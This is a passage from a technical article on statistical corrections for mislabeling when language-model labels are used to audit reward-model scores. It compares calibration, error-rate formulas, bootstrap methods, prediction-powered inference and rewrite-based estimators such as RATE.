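In the running example the labeler flags 31% of responses, so the prevalence is 0.21/0.70, or 0.30, which is correct. The auditor can now work out that false alarms are 7% of all responses and misses 6%. Wrong labels therefore make up 0.07/0.31, or 22.6%, of the flagged group and 0.06/0.69, or 8.7%, of the unflagged group. Let d be the sum of these two shares, 0.313. Aigner's formula then becomes

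naive coefficient = true effect × (1 − d)

Dividing the naive coefficient of 0.687 by 0.687 gives 1.0.

The correction works even if the feature was more common in the sample that supplied the error rates, because the prevalence comes from the audited responses. In the earlier example where the prevalence fell from 30% to 10%, the corrected coefficient is again 1.0.

The corrected coefficient depends heavily on the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 gives 0.87, and assuming 0.85 gives 1.22. Mistakes of this size are quite possible, because if people measured the specificity on 200 responses, about 140 of which lacked the feature, its 95% interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.95. Sensitivity matters less here, since values of 0.70 and 0.90 instead of 0.80 give 1.08 and 0.95.

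When a feature is rare, small mistakes in the assumed error rates can change the corrected coefficient a lot. For the feature present in 1% of responses, the labeler with a specificity of 0.99 gave a naive coefficient of 0.44. Correcting it with an assumed specificity of 0.995 raises it only to 0.62, while assuming 0.985 raises it to 2.7. The confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. A simple way to do this is to draw many plausible pairs of rates, repeat the correction with each pair on a fresh resample of the responses, and take the middle 95% of the results.

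We can also use the formula to find error rates that don't fit the data. GPT-4-turbo found insults in less than 1% of the responses that Revel and colleagues studied. A false-alarm rate of 1% cannot hold for that dataset, because it would imply a negative prevalence.

Auditors can use this method only if someone publishes the statistics it requires. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) points out that in clinical research, the team that validates a model is typically not the team that analyzes its output, and the validation data are rarely shared with the dataset. It proposes that validators report the summary statistics that analysts need for a correction. For a labeler of yes-or-no features, these would include both error rates and the number of checked responses used to estimate each, since a single accuracy figure is not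 enough.

### Small errors in large datasets

Battaglia and colleagues developed a correction that also allows for other regressors, such as length. In the setting they study, false alarms become rarer as datasets grow, so that

κ = √(number of responses) × (share of all responses that are false alarms)

approaches a fixed number. The larger κ is, the further off center the usual confidence intervals are. Battaglia and colleagues suggest reporting an estimate of κ with the results. With 10,000 responses, the running example has a κ of 100 × 0.07, or 7.

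The correction estimates the bias and subtracts it from the naive coefficient. With one feature and no other regressors, this amounts to

corrected coefficient = naive coefficient × (1 + d)

The exact correction divides by 1 − d instead. The two nearly agree when errors are rare, but in the running example the approximation gives 0.90 instead of 1.0. (The original version uses only the false-alarm rate and assumes that misses are equally common.)

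Their main example is the pay gap between remote and other jobs. They estimated a separate gap for each occupation, using all US job postings from January 2022 that stated a wage (about 1.27 million). The classifier agreed with human labels on 98% of test texts, but the correction still raised the average size of the coefficients from 0.226 to 0.337 in log pay.

Hotel and restaurant jobs in San Diego are a harder case, because the classifier flagged only 2.4% of the 16,315 postings as remote. False alarms made up an estimated 0.9% of all postings, or more than a third of those flagged. The correction raised the pay gap from 0.649 to 0.897. The 95% interval widened from 0.600–0.697 to 0.668–1.126, mainly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 1,000 postings. With d at about 0.38, errors are too common to meet the theory's assumption that they are rare, and dividing 0.649 by 1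 − d would give about 1.05.

### Bootstrapping the bias

An ordinary bootstrap can't reveal this bias, because it resamples responses with the labels they already have and adds no new labeling errors. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, solve this by creating artificial datasets in which the truth is known. Each round of their coupled-label bootstrap has four steps:

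1. Draw the two error rates at random around their measured values, with more spread if people checked fewer responses.
2. Give every response an artificial true label and an artificial automatic label. The two disagree at the drawn rates, and otherwise they usually match the real automatic label.
3. Calculate an artificial reward from the artificial true label, the naive coefficients and the response's own residual, multiplied by a random number.
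4. Regress the artificial rewards on the artificial automatic labels.

The naive coefficient is the true effect in the artificial data, so the difference between it and the average coefficient from the new regressions estimates the bias. In San Diego, the naive coefficient was 0.65 and the new coefficients averaged about 0.40. Adding the difference of 0.25 to 0.65 gives a corrected estimate of 0.90.

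This is much like running MC-SIMEX with one extra round of error and extrapolating along a straight line. It therefore has the same weakness when errors are common, and would give an estimate of about 0.90 in the running example, where the true effect is 1.0.

A simpler bootstrap treats the real automatic labels as the truth and adds errors to them. Christensen and colleagues show that this generally fails if the feature is correlated with other regressors. In a simulation with 16,000 observations, half of them with the feature, false alarms and misses each made up 0.8% of the data. The naive 95% intervals never contained the true value, while those from the simpler bootstrap contained it 62% of the time and those from the coupled-label bootstrap 78%. Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates and adjusting for rare features raised the coupled-label figure to 95%. But in the hardest case,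 where 5% of 8,000 observations had the feature and a third of the flags were wrong, the improved version's intervals contained the true value only 79% of the time.

The method requires errors to be rare and essentially unrelated to the other regressors and to the part of the reward that the regression doesn't explain. Farahat raises three objections.

A corrected coefficient still estimates a single effect. If flattery raises the reward more in short answers than in long ones, the coefficient is a weighted average of those effects. A regression gives more weight to the effect on the smaller group. For example, with 13% of job postings remote, 81% of the weight falls on the effect for remote jobs. Correcting the coefficient recovers this average but not the separate effects.

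Farahat also objects that errors may be related to the outcome, as they were on LinkedIn. This is the most serious objection for an audit. In the earlier example, where the missed flattering responses scored higher than the caught ones, correcting with known error rates gives the same wrong answer as calibration, 0.84 instead of 1.0.

The bootstrap takes a separate rate for each kind of error, so the last objection, that the method assumes as many false alarms as misses, seems too strong. Christensen and colleagues give equal numbers as part of one way to satisfy their conditions, not as a requirement. They did assume equal rates in San Diego, where nobody had read the unflagged postings, but doubling the assumed rate of misses changed the corrected estimate only from 0.899 to 0.905. Random misses hardly matter when the unflagged group is so large. Misses concentrated among well-paid jobs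 could matter much more, and doubling the rate doesn't test for that.

Farahat accepts that error rates are the right tool when nobody can observe the truth and the outcome for the same records.

### Modeling the truth in unchecked responses

If people have checked some of the audited responses, the auditor can drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the reward. TeBlunthuis and colleagues do this with a likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under a given set of coefficients. With x for the true feature (1 if present, 0 if absent), the contribution of one response is

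P(x given the other regressors) × P(label given x, the reward and the other regressors) × P(reward given x and the other regressors)

For a checked response, the auditor calculates the product with x set to the reference label. For an unchecked response, the auditor calculates it with x = 1 and with x = 0, then adds the two results. Software then finds the coefficients that make the whole dataset most probable.

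The rewards therefore help identify which labels are wrong. In the running example, 77% of flagged responses are flattering. If the scores of otherwise similar responses have a standard deviation of 2 points, a flagged response that scores 3 has an 86% chance of being flattering, and one that scores −2 has a 65% chance. Regression calibration would use 77% for both.

The middle term lets the labeler's error rates vary with the reward. If the labeler misses flattery more often in high-scoring responses, the checked responses show this and the likelihood accounts for it.

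TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared this approach with three others in simulations, and summarized when each is effective:

| Method | Random errors in a feature | Errors in a feature related to the outcome | Random errors in the outcome | Errors in the outcome related to a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (Fong and Tyler's version) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
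| Pseudo-likelihood | No | No | No | No |
| Full likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns matter for audits in which a language model, rather than a person, chooses the preferred response. TeBlunthuis and colleagues show the danger using Perspective, a classifier that detects toxic language, and 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it too often flagged comments that mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. When they used its labels as the outcome, comments with more likes seemed slightly less toxic, but human labels showed no such relationship.

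Corrections of this kind are rare. A review of 48 studies that used text classifiers found that 85% reported measures such as precision, but only one study corrected for the errors.

Battaglia and colleagues also estimate true features and coefficients together, and their method can do so without any reference labels. PyPI's *ValidMLInference*, the page for their software, includes a simulation with 16,000 automatically labeled observations and 1,000 checked ones. The true effect was 1.0, and 5% of observations had the feature:

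| Method | Average estimate | Average standard error | 95% intervals that contain 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | 0.833 | 0.021 | 0% |
| Regression on the 1,000 checked observations only | 1.000 | 0.071 | 94.1% |
| Correction that adds the estimated bias | 0.971 | 0.062 | 87.8% |
| Multiplicative correction | 1.003 | 0.064 | 88.7% |
| Joint estimation without reference labels | 0.998 | 0.031 | 95.5% |

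This simulation favors joint estimation, which helps explain its remarkably good results. Outcomes averaged 10 without the feature and 11 with it, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5, so the outcome alone nearly reveals which cases have the feature. The method also correctly assumed that outcomes were bell-shaped. In the running example the two groups also differ by 1 point, but with a standard deviation of 2 their scores overlap almost completely. The estimate would then depend heavily on the assumed shape of the reward distribution, and an auditor has little reason to trust that assumption.

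The two corrections have standard errors of 0.062 and 0.064, only slightly below the 0.071 from using the 1,000 checked observations alone. An auditor who has rewards for the checked responses should therefore compare the corrected estimate with the one from those responses alone. Known error rates are most useful when the checked responses have no rewards.

### With no checked responses

An auditor who doesn't know the error rates can still limit the range of possible effects. Bollinger showed in 1996 how to do this for a yes-or-no feature with random errors and a labeler that is better than guessing. The naive coefficient is the lower limit for a positive effect, because such errors can only shrink it. The upper limit comes from the fact that the feature can't explain more than all of the variation in the reward. With q for the flagged share, b for the naive coefficient, and v for the variance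 of the reward divided by its covariance with the label, it is the larger of

q × b + (1 − q) × v and (1 − q) × b + q × v

In the running example, v is 28.6 and the limits on the true effect are 0.69 and about 20. The upper limit is useless because flattery explains only a small part of the variation in scores. Even rough knowledge of the labeler's error rates can lower it considerably. If the auditor is confident that at most 40% of flags are wrong and at most 15% of unflagged responses have the feature, then d is at most 0.55 and the true effect is at most 0.69/0.45, or about 1.5. *Econometric Inference with Machine-Learned Proxies* (2026) derives bounds by combining datasets.

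Comparing the answers of several labelers can also give their error rates, if they make independent mistakes. Three yes-or-no labelers can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each labeler's sensitivity and specificity. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* uses multiple imperfect measurements in this way. If the labelers share mistakes, they look more accurate than they are, and the correction will usually be too small.

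Neither approach protects against errors that are related to the reward. For those, an auditor can work out how large the errors would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the naive coefficient for flattery is 0.69, but flattery really has no effect. False alarms could explain the whole coefficient if the responses that the labeler wrongly flagged scored high for some other reason, such as warmth. The extra score they would need is the coefficient divided by the share of flags that are wrong:

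| Share of flags that are wrong | Extra score needed to explain a coefficient of 0.69 | In standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.7 points | 6.9 |
| 10% | 6.9 points | 3.4 |
| 23% | 3.0 points | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.7 points | 0.9 |

If at most 10% of the flags are wrong, false alarms are very unlikely to explain the result. If 40% are wrong, a strong preference for warmth or length in the reward model could be enough to explain it. A weaker preference would be enough if the labeler also tended to miss flattery in low-scoring responses.

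The honesty penalty that Revel and colleagues found is much easier to explain by labeling error. Their coefficient of −0.17 means that responses labeled dishonest scored 0.17 points higher than similar ones labeled honest. If 40% of the "dishonest" labels were wrong, the mislabeled responses would need to score only about 0.43 points higher than others with the same labels to produce the whole gap. That difference is small on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2, and a mild preference for long answers could account for it.

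Even random errors can change how features rank. The measured coefficient was 2.09 for harmlessness and 1.08 for helpfulness. If the harmlessness labels were perfect, helpfulness would have the larger true coefficient if label errors had shrunk its measured one to less than 51% of its true size. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a labeler with 87% accuracy shrank a coefficient to 31% of its true size. Errors in the harmlessness labels would have shrunk that coefficient too, so the true ranking depends on which feature GPT-4-turbo labeled more accurately.

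### When is a weaker labeler good enough?

A good correction makes the choice of labeler less important. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, argue that researchers often don't need the best available model. In their view, misclassification usually causes moderate attenuation and rarely overturns a conclusion, so checks and corrections matter more than the choice of model. Weaker open models also have an advantage for audits, because other researchers can rerun the same version years later.

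Bisbee and Spirling tested a correction based on known error rates, called bias-adjusted least squares, with labels from 14 OpenAI models that had guessed the parties of politicians in 11 countries from their tweets. The correction worked well across models, but Bisbee and Spirling had constructed the outcome to be unrelated to the errors. They note that the errors were related to other outcomes.

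In their second case, three GPT models labeled social media posts for offensiveness, wrongly flagging about 15% of inoffensive posts and missing 34% to 42% of offensive ones. They warn that their correction might fail or inflate the estimates in this case because the error rates differ so much between the two kinds of post. Unequal rates alone would not bias the closed-form correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity separately.

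About 28% of those posts were offensive. By Aigner's formula, a true effect of 1.0 would be estimated at 0.44 to 0.50, even if the errors were random. An estimate that low is acceptable for detecting an effect, but not for comparing its size with others.

Bisbee and Spirling recommend checking how common the feature is, how it correlates with the other regressors, and whether labeling errors are related to the feature's true value or the outcome. These checks require a reference sample, which they suggest either people or a leading language model could label. People are the safer choice for an audit because a language model may make the same mistakes as the labeler being checked.

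A cheap labeler can be good value if its error rates are well measured. The labeler in the running example needs about 2.1 times as many responses as a perfect one to detect a small effect, so if it costs a tenth as much per response, the total labeling cost is about a fifth as high. The savings are better spent on human readings than on more automatic labels.

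## Can a correction avoid assumptions about the errors?

Calibration, SIMEX and corrections from known error rates can all fail when labeling errors are related to the reward. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the bias directly. If people have checked a random subsample of the audited responses, the auditor runs the regression on that subsample twice, once with reference labels and once with automatic ones. The difference between the two coefficients estimates the bias, whatever its cause:

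corrected coefficient = naive coefficient on all responses + (coefficient with reference labels − coefficient with automatic labels, both in the subsample)

In the running example, the naive coefficient on 10,000 responses is 0.69. Suppose people check 200 of them, and regressions on those 200 give a coefficient of 1.04 with reference labels and 0.71 with automatic ones. The automatic labels lowered the coefficient by 0.33 in the subsample, so the auditor adds 0.33 to 0.69 and gets 1.02.

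Several methods share this idea. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) introduced prediction-powered inference, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning. The formula above comes from a paper published in 2000. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls it Predict-Then-Debias and extends it to more kinds of sample. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (Carlson and Dell, 2025) shows that all of these are special cases of older methods for missing data, in which the reference label is the missing value.

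### Why the cause of the errors does not matter

A random subsample contains the same kinds of labeling error as the full dataset, in about the same proportions and with the same relation to the reward. The naive coefficient therefore has about the same bias in both, apart from chance, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes it.

The two examples where calibration failed show this. When the missed flattering responses scored higher than the caught ones, calibration reached only 0.84. In a large subsample, the reference labels would give 1.0 and the automatic labels 0.575, so the correction adds the difference of 0.425 to the naive estimate of 0.575 and reaches 1.0. When the reward model rewarded only warmth, calibration enlarged the false flattery effect of 0.23. Here the reference labels would give zero, so the correction subtracts 0.23 and brings the estimate to zero.

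Carlson and Dell prove that the corrected estimate converges to the right value for any fixed set of predictions, including poor ones. Corrected coefficients from two labelers should therefore agree, apart from sampling error, even if the uncorrected coefficients have opposite signs. Researchers then have much less reason to try different prompts until one gives a convenient result.

The auditor can even let the labeler see the reward. Carlson and Dell point out that this would normally make the feature depend on the outcome and bias the regression, but here the correction removes the bias and the extra information can improve precision. If the auditor trains the labeler on checked responses, the correction must use other checked responses, because a model makes fewer mistakes on its training data.

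### What the correction still requires

The auditor has to know each response's chance of selection, and none of these chances can be zero. If the chances differ, both subsample regressions need sampling weights. Prediction-powered inference in its original form assumes equal chances, while design-based supervised learning and Predict-Then-Debias allow them to differ.

Readers can accidentally bias a random sample. Carlson and Dell describe a researcher who starts reading a text, finds it hard to judge and skips it. The remaining texts are easier than average, so the labeler's mistakes on hard ones go uncorrected. If some texts are unreadable, Carlson and Dell recommend a rule that removes them from the whole dataset.

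If readers check whole pairs, the bootstrap also has to resample whole pairs. Kluger and colleagues warn that treating grouped records as independent can make the intervals too narrow.

The reference labels must also be accurate. If readers repeat half of the labeler's mistakes, as in an earlier example, regression on their labels gives 0.84 for a true effect of 1.0. The corrected coefficient also approaches 0.84, rather than 1.0, as the readers label more responses.

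*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Researchers have a random sample of the human labels judged more carefully, a step called adjudication, and nest a second correction inside the first. For example, ordinary readers might check 1,000 responses, and an expert panel might check 150 of those. The first correction removes the automatic labeler's errors relative to the readers, and the second removes the readers' errors relative to the panel. Dell and Rambachan argue that such careful judgment is now practical because the best available procedure no longer has to be applied to the whole dataset.

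### Errors in the features

Most presentations of these methods describe correcting an outcome, such as a language model's guess at which response people would prefer. This is the easier case because, as Ludwig and colleagues show, the bias equals the coefficient from regressing the labeling errors on the features. The auditor can estimate that coefficient in the subsample and subtract it.

Design-based supervised learning gets the same effect by correcting each label. With π for the chance of selection,

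corrected label = automatic label + (reference label − automatic label) / π

The second term applies only to checked responses. With 200 of 10,000 checked, π is 0.02, so a miss becomes 50 and a false alarm becomes −49. These values make no sense as labels for single responses, but the average of the corrected labels over all responses is right, and an ordinary regression with the corrected labels as the outcome gives the right coefficients in a large sample.

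The same trick fails when the label is a feature, because values like 50 and −49 greatly increase the feature's variance, which shrinks the coefficient. In the running example, the variance would rise from 0.21 to about 6.6, and the estimated effect of flattery would be 0.03 instead of 1.0.

Ludwig and colleagues therefore correct the covariance and the variance separately, then divide one by the other:

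| | Automatic labels | Difference found in a large subsample | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of feature and reward | 0.147 | +0.063 | 0.210 |
| Variance of feature | 0.214 | −0.004 | 0.210 |
| Coefficient | 0.69 | | 1.00 |

Carlson and Dell explain that, for a feature measured on a scale, the auditor has to correct the average of the squared feature, which is different from squaring the corrected labels. If the regression includes other regressors, the auditor also has to correct the products of the feature with each of them.

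Predict-Then-Debias avoids this bookkeeping because it corrects the coefficient after the regression has been run. The auditor needs only software that runs the original regression, and can use the same procedure for logistic regression, where calibration is only approximate. Some versions of prediction-powered inference instead correct the loss, the measure of misfit that a regression minimizes. Kluger and colleagues point out that the corrected loss can be nonconvex when features are mislabeled, so the usual proof that the intervals are valid no longer applies.

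### How well it works in tests

Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on 18 text-classification tasks with labels from language models. They report low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The method's overall error was comparable to that of methods that aim only at accurate predictions. In these tests the labeled variable was the outcome, and they mention text used as a predictor as a different setting.

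Ludwig and colleagues tested the harder case with 10,000 bills from the US Congress. The feature was a bill's policy topic, and the outcomes included the sponsor's party. Trained annotators had labeled every bill, so the true coefficients were known. In each of 1,000 rounds, Ludwig and colleagues drew 5,000 bills, revealed the annotators' labels for 250 of them, and calculated 95% intervals with and without the correction. They did this for many combinations of topic, outcome, prompt and labeler.

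In the median case, the uncorrected intervals contained the true coefficient 90% to 93% of the time, depending on the labeler. But in the worst twentieth of cases, they contained it at most 36% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 64% with GPT-4o. After correction, median coverage was 93% for every labeler, and coverage was at least about 90% in all but the worst twentieth of cases. With only 125 checked bills, median coverage with correction fell to about 90%. Many of these regressions hardly needed correcting, but a researcher without checked bills could not have known which ones did.

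Kluger and colleagues tested a correction for mislabeled features in a regression of house prices. The features included the brightness of lights at night and the length of roads, both estimated from daytime satellite images. Without the correction, the regression consistently overestimated the effect of night lights, so the labeling errors did not simply shrink the estimate toward zero. With 1,500 of 40,000 places checked, the corrected estimates centered on the right value and varied less than estimates from the checked places alone.

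### How much precision the automatic labels add

The checked responses alone give an unbiased estimate, so the automatic labels are worth using only if they make it more precise. In the running example, with 200 of 10,000 responses checked, the standard error is 0.31 from the checked responses alone and 0.25 after the simple correction. Using the 10,000 automatic labels therefore narrows the interval by about a fifth.

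With poor labels, the simple correction can be less precise than the checked responses alone, because it adds the noise of two more regressions. A tuned version solves this with a weight w:

corrected coefficient = coefficient with reference labels + w × (naive coefficient on all responses − naive coefficient in the subsample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the automatic labels. Any fixed weight gives the right answer in a large sample, because the two naive coefficients in the bracket estimate the same number. The auditor is therefore free to choose the weight that gives the smallest standard error:

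w = covariance of the two subsample coefficients / variance of the naive subsample coefficient

The bootstrap supplies both quantities. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.68. Using it changes the corrected coefficient from 1.02 to 1.03 and its standard error from 0.25 to 0.23.

Kluger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the estimate with the best weight is never less precise than the one from the checked responses alone. When responses have equal chances of selection, the gain for a single coefficient is

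variance with tuning / variance from checked responses alone = 1 − (1 − share checked) × ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two subsample coefficients over repeated samples. If errors are random and the feature explains little of the variation in scores, ρ² is close to the label's reliability. These are the results for a feature with a prevalence of 30% and labelers of different quality:

| Sensitivity / specificity | Reliability | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, tuned | Checked responses that would give the same precision alone |
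|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2,400 |
| 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 640 |
| 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 370 |
| 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 230 |

With an excellent labeler, 200 readings give an estimate as precise as 2,400 readings would alone, while a poor labeler adds almost nothing. In the last row, the simple correction gives a larger standard error than the 0.31 from the checked responses alone. Labeling more responses would barely help, since even with unlimited labels from the third labeler, 200 readings would be as precise as about 375 at most.

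For an audit with several features, Kluger and colleagues recommend one weight per coefficient, which would mean 19 weights for the audit by Revel and colleagues. Using every naive coefficient to correct each coefficient would require 361. In the experiments, using every coefficient this way made the intervals only slightly narrower and sometimes less reliable.

Comparing responses within pairs reduces the gain because it lowers reliability. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the reliability of the labeled difference is about 0.22, so tuning would make the interval about 11% narrower than one based on the checked pairs alone.

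This means that confirming the honesty penalty reported by Revel and colleagues would take many human labels. Their coefficient of −0.17 had a standard error of 0.015 with 160,800 pairs. If readers' honesty labels varied about as much as GPT-4-turbo's, readers would have to label roughly 5,000 pairs for a penalty of that size to be two standard errors from zero. Also using the automatic labels, which have a reliability of 0.22, would reduce this to about 3,900 pairs. Readers would also have to label the other 18 features on the same responses.

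### Comparison with error-rate corrections

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this family with the formula that recovers prevalence from the flagged share, sensitivity and specificity. The paper studies averages, such as how often people prefer one chatbot to another. It proves that even simple prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate formula unless the labeler is perfect, and that the tuned version is the most precise possible for yes-or-no labels.

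They also tested the methods on votes from LMArena, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of chatbots. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 guessed the voters' choices, and the methods saw 10% of the actual votes:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.27–0.30 |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Error-rate formula | 0.76–0.96 |

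The error-rate intervals were so wide that they were almost useless, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. The uncorrected intervals were worse, and in three of the six combinations of labeler and chatbot pair they never contained the true win rate. But even with the tuned method, the automatic labels added little precision. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. There was little precision to gain because sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14 to 1.46, where guessing gives 1.

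For a regression coefficient, the ranking can reverse. In the running example, with random errors and 200 checked responses, calibration and the error-rate correction both have a standard error of about 0.11, compared with 0.23 for the tuned correction. Both methods assume that the errors are unrelated to the reward, so they can use all 10,000 rewards to estimate the effect and need the checked responses only to measure the error rates. The tuned correction has to estimate how errors and rewards are related from only 200 rewards. The assumption gives no such advantage for an average, which involves no second variable.

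When the assumption is false, the better method depends on the number of readings. In the example where the missed flattering responses scored 0.5 points higher, the typical error with 200 readings, counting both bias and imprecision, is 0.19 for calibration and 0.23 for the tuned correction. With 1,000 readings, it is 0.18 for calibration and 0.11 for the tuned correction. Even with 200 readings, the calibrated interval centers on 0.84, so it will contain the true effect less often than it should.

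*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference at different numbers of expert labels and finds a similar tradeoff between bias and variance. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* reports that the benchmark often favored design-based supervised learning, though the results varied by setting.

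### Choosing a correction

Multiple imputation and full likelihood also allow errors to depend on the reward, but they need a correct model of that dependence. Kluger and colleagues cite experiments in which 95% intervals from multiple imputation contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Can errors be related to the reward? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
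| Checked responses alone | Random subsample with reference labels and rewards | Yes | Wide intervals |
| Regression calibration | Checked subsample, with or without rewards | No | Only approximate in logistic regression |
| SIMEX | Size of the errors and how they are correlated | No | Result depends on the extrapolation curve |
| Known error rates | Sensitivity and specificity that hold for the audited responses | No | Very sensitive to small mistakes in the rates when the feature is rare |
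| Full likelihood or multiple imputation | Checked subsample with rewards, and a model of the errors | Yes, if the model is right | A wrong model biases the result |
| Correction from checked differences (tuned) | Random subsample with known chances of selection, reference labels and rewards | Yes, in any way | Little gain over the checked responses alone if the labels are poor |

Every method in the table depends on reliable reference labels, which either the auditor collects or someone else has already used to measure the error rates.

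The tuned correction is usually the best default for an audit of reward scores, because scoring the checked responses takes very little compute and a labeler and a reward model may well share mistakes. Calibration makes more sense when the auditor can get only a few hundred readings and has good reason to think the errors are random. The auditor can calculate both estimates from the same readings. A gap between them too large to be due to chance would show that the calibration's assumptions are wrong, but with 200 readings only a very large gap could be distinguished from chance.

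## Does editing the responses avoid the problem?

An auditor can change one feature of a response and score both versions instead of correcting the labels. This is easy with a reward model because it can score any text, whereas people would have to judge every new version.

If the auditor adds a flattering sentence to a response that had none, the auditor knows which version flatters without needing a label. The two versions are otherwise identical, so properties missing from the auditor's list can't distort the comparison as they can in a regression. The estimate can also be more precise. In the running example, a regression on 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.14. Editing only 200 responses gives a standard error of 0.04 if the effect of adding flattery varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.5.

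All this assumes that the edits work. Editing thousands of responses by hand is slow, so auditors usually have a language model do it. This rewriter may fail to change the feature, or may change other features too. Both are measurement errors, because the auditor is then wrong about what the edit changed.

### Failed edits

Suppose adding flattery raises the score by 1.0 point, but only 80% of the rewrites add it, and the rewrites change nothing else. The average difference is 0.80 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80 points, so the estimated effect is a fifth too small. Aigner's formula gives the same result when the rewritten and original responses take the place of the flagged and unflagged groups.

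Labeling errors can also bias the measured effect when the auditor uses automatic labels to decide which responses to edit. In the running example, 60 of the 690 unflagged responses already contain flattery. If adding more flattery to those has no effect, and 80% of the other edits work, the measured effect is 0.73. Removing flattery from the 310 flagged responses gives only 0.62, because 70 of them had none to remove.

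More edits would not remove this bias, but people can measure it by reading a sample of the edited pairs. If 160 of 200 edits worked, dividing the measured effect of 0.80 by the success rate of 0.80 gives the correct effect, 1.00. The uncertainty in the success rate alone would give a range of about 0.94 to 1.07.

### Side effects

An edit meant to change one feature can also change others, which can bias the estimate in either direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a length edit with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also contains more technical language and new details, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day, so a higher score could be due to the length, the technical language or the added details.

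*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains another example. A rewriter had to add a question to a response about which type of wave the user meant, and it put this question in place of an irrelevant one about waves on the moon. The score rose from −4.2 to −1.7, but some of that increase may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

### How RATE cancels side effects

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, try to cancel side effects by rewriting each response twice. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. For flattery, the procedure would be:

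1. Take a response and its label. If the label says that it doesn't flatter, have a language model add flattery and change nothing else.
2. Have the model rewrite the result to remove the flattery again.
3. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without flattery from the score of the version with it. Ignore the original.
4. For responses labeled flattering, remove the flattery first and then add it back.
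5. Average the differences over all responses.

The auditor can also average the two groups separately, since removing flattery from flattering responses may have a different effect from adding it to others. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

Suppose flattery adds 1.0 point to the reward, and every rewrite also fixes typos, which adds 0.5. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an estimated flattery effect of 1.5 when the rewriter adds flattery and 0.5 when it removes flattery. If 30% of the responses contain flattery, the average estimate is 1.2. RATE gives the correct 1.0 because it compares two versions without typos.

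Ignoring the original also keeps labeling errors from shrinking the average effect, as long as both edits work. If the original's label is wrong, the rewriter starts with the wrong edit, but the two rewrites still differ in flattery.

RATE does not remove the bias from failed edits, however, and can increase it. If each edit independently has an 80% chance of working, both work only 64% of the time, and a true effect of 1.0 is estimated as 0.64. If both edits fail on the same responses, the estimate is 0.80.

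### What RATE assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that an edit's side effects don't depend on its direction, so the rewriter is as likely to fix typos when adding flattery as when removing it. The second is that the side effects and the attribute contribute separately to the score. If flattery raised the score only in polished text, and rewriting polished every response, RATE would overstate flattery's effect on the scores of the original responses.

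The first assumption can easily fail. If adding flattery also lengthens a response, and removing flattery shortens it, the two rewrites differ in length as well as flattery. If the extra length adds 0.3 points, RATE gives 1.3.

These are three of the sentiment edits that Reber and colleagues print, on responses from hh-rlhf. The scores come from ArmoRM, an open reward model with a much narrower scale than the one in the running example:

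| What the rewriter did | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | RATE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a question about "task rabbit" instead of asking what it meant | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Changed what a degree is "able to" provide to what it is "unable to" provide, then changed it back | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| Softened a list of symptoms, then apparently left it unchanged | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0 |

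In the first row, the score rose by 0.031 when an answer replaced the question. Both rewrites are answers, so RATE removes that part of the change. In the second row, only the negative version contains the false statement, so the effect attributed to sentiment may instead be a penalty for being wrong. The third row looks like a failed edit, which adds a zero to the average.

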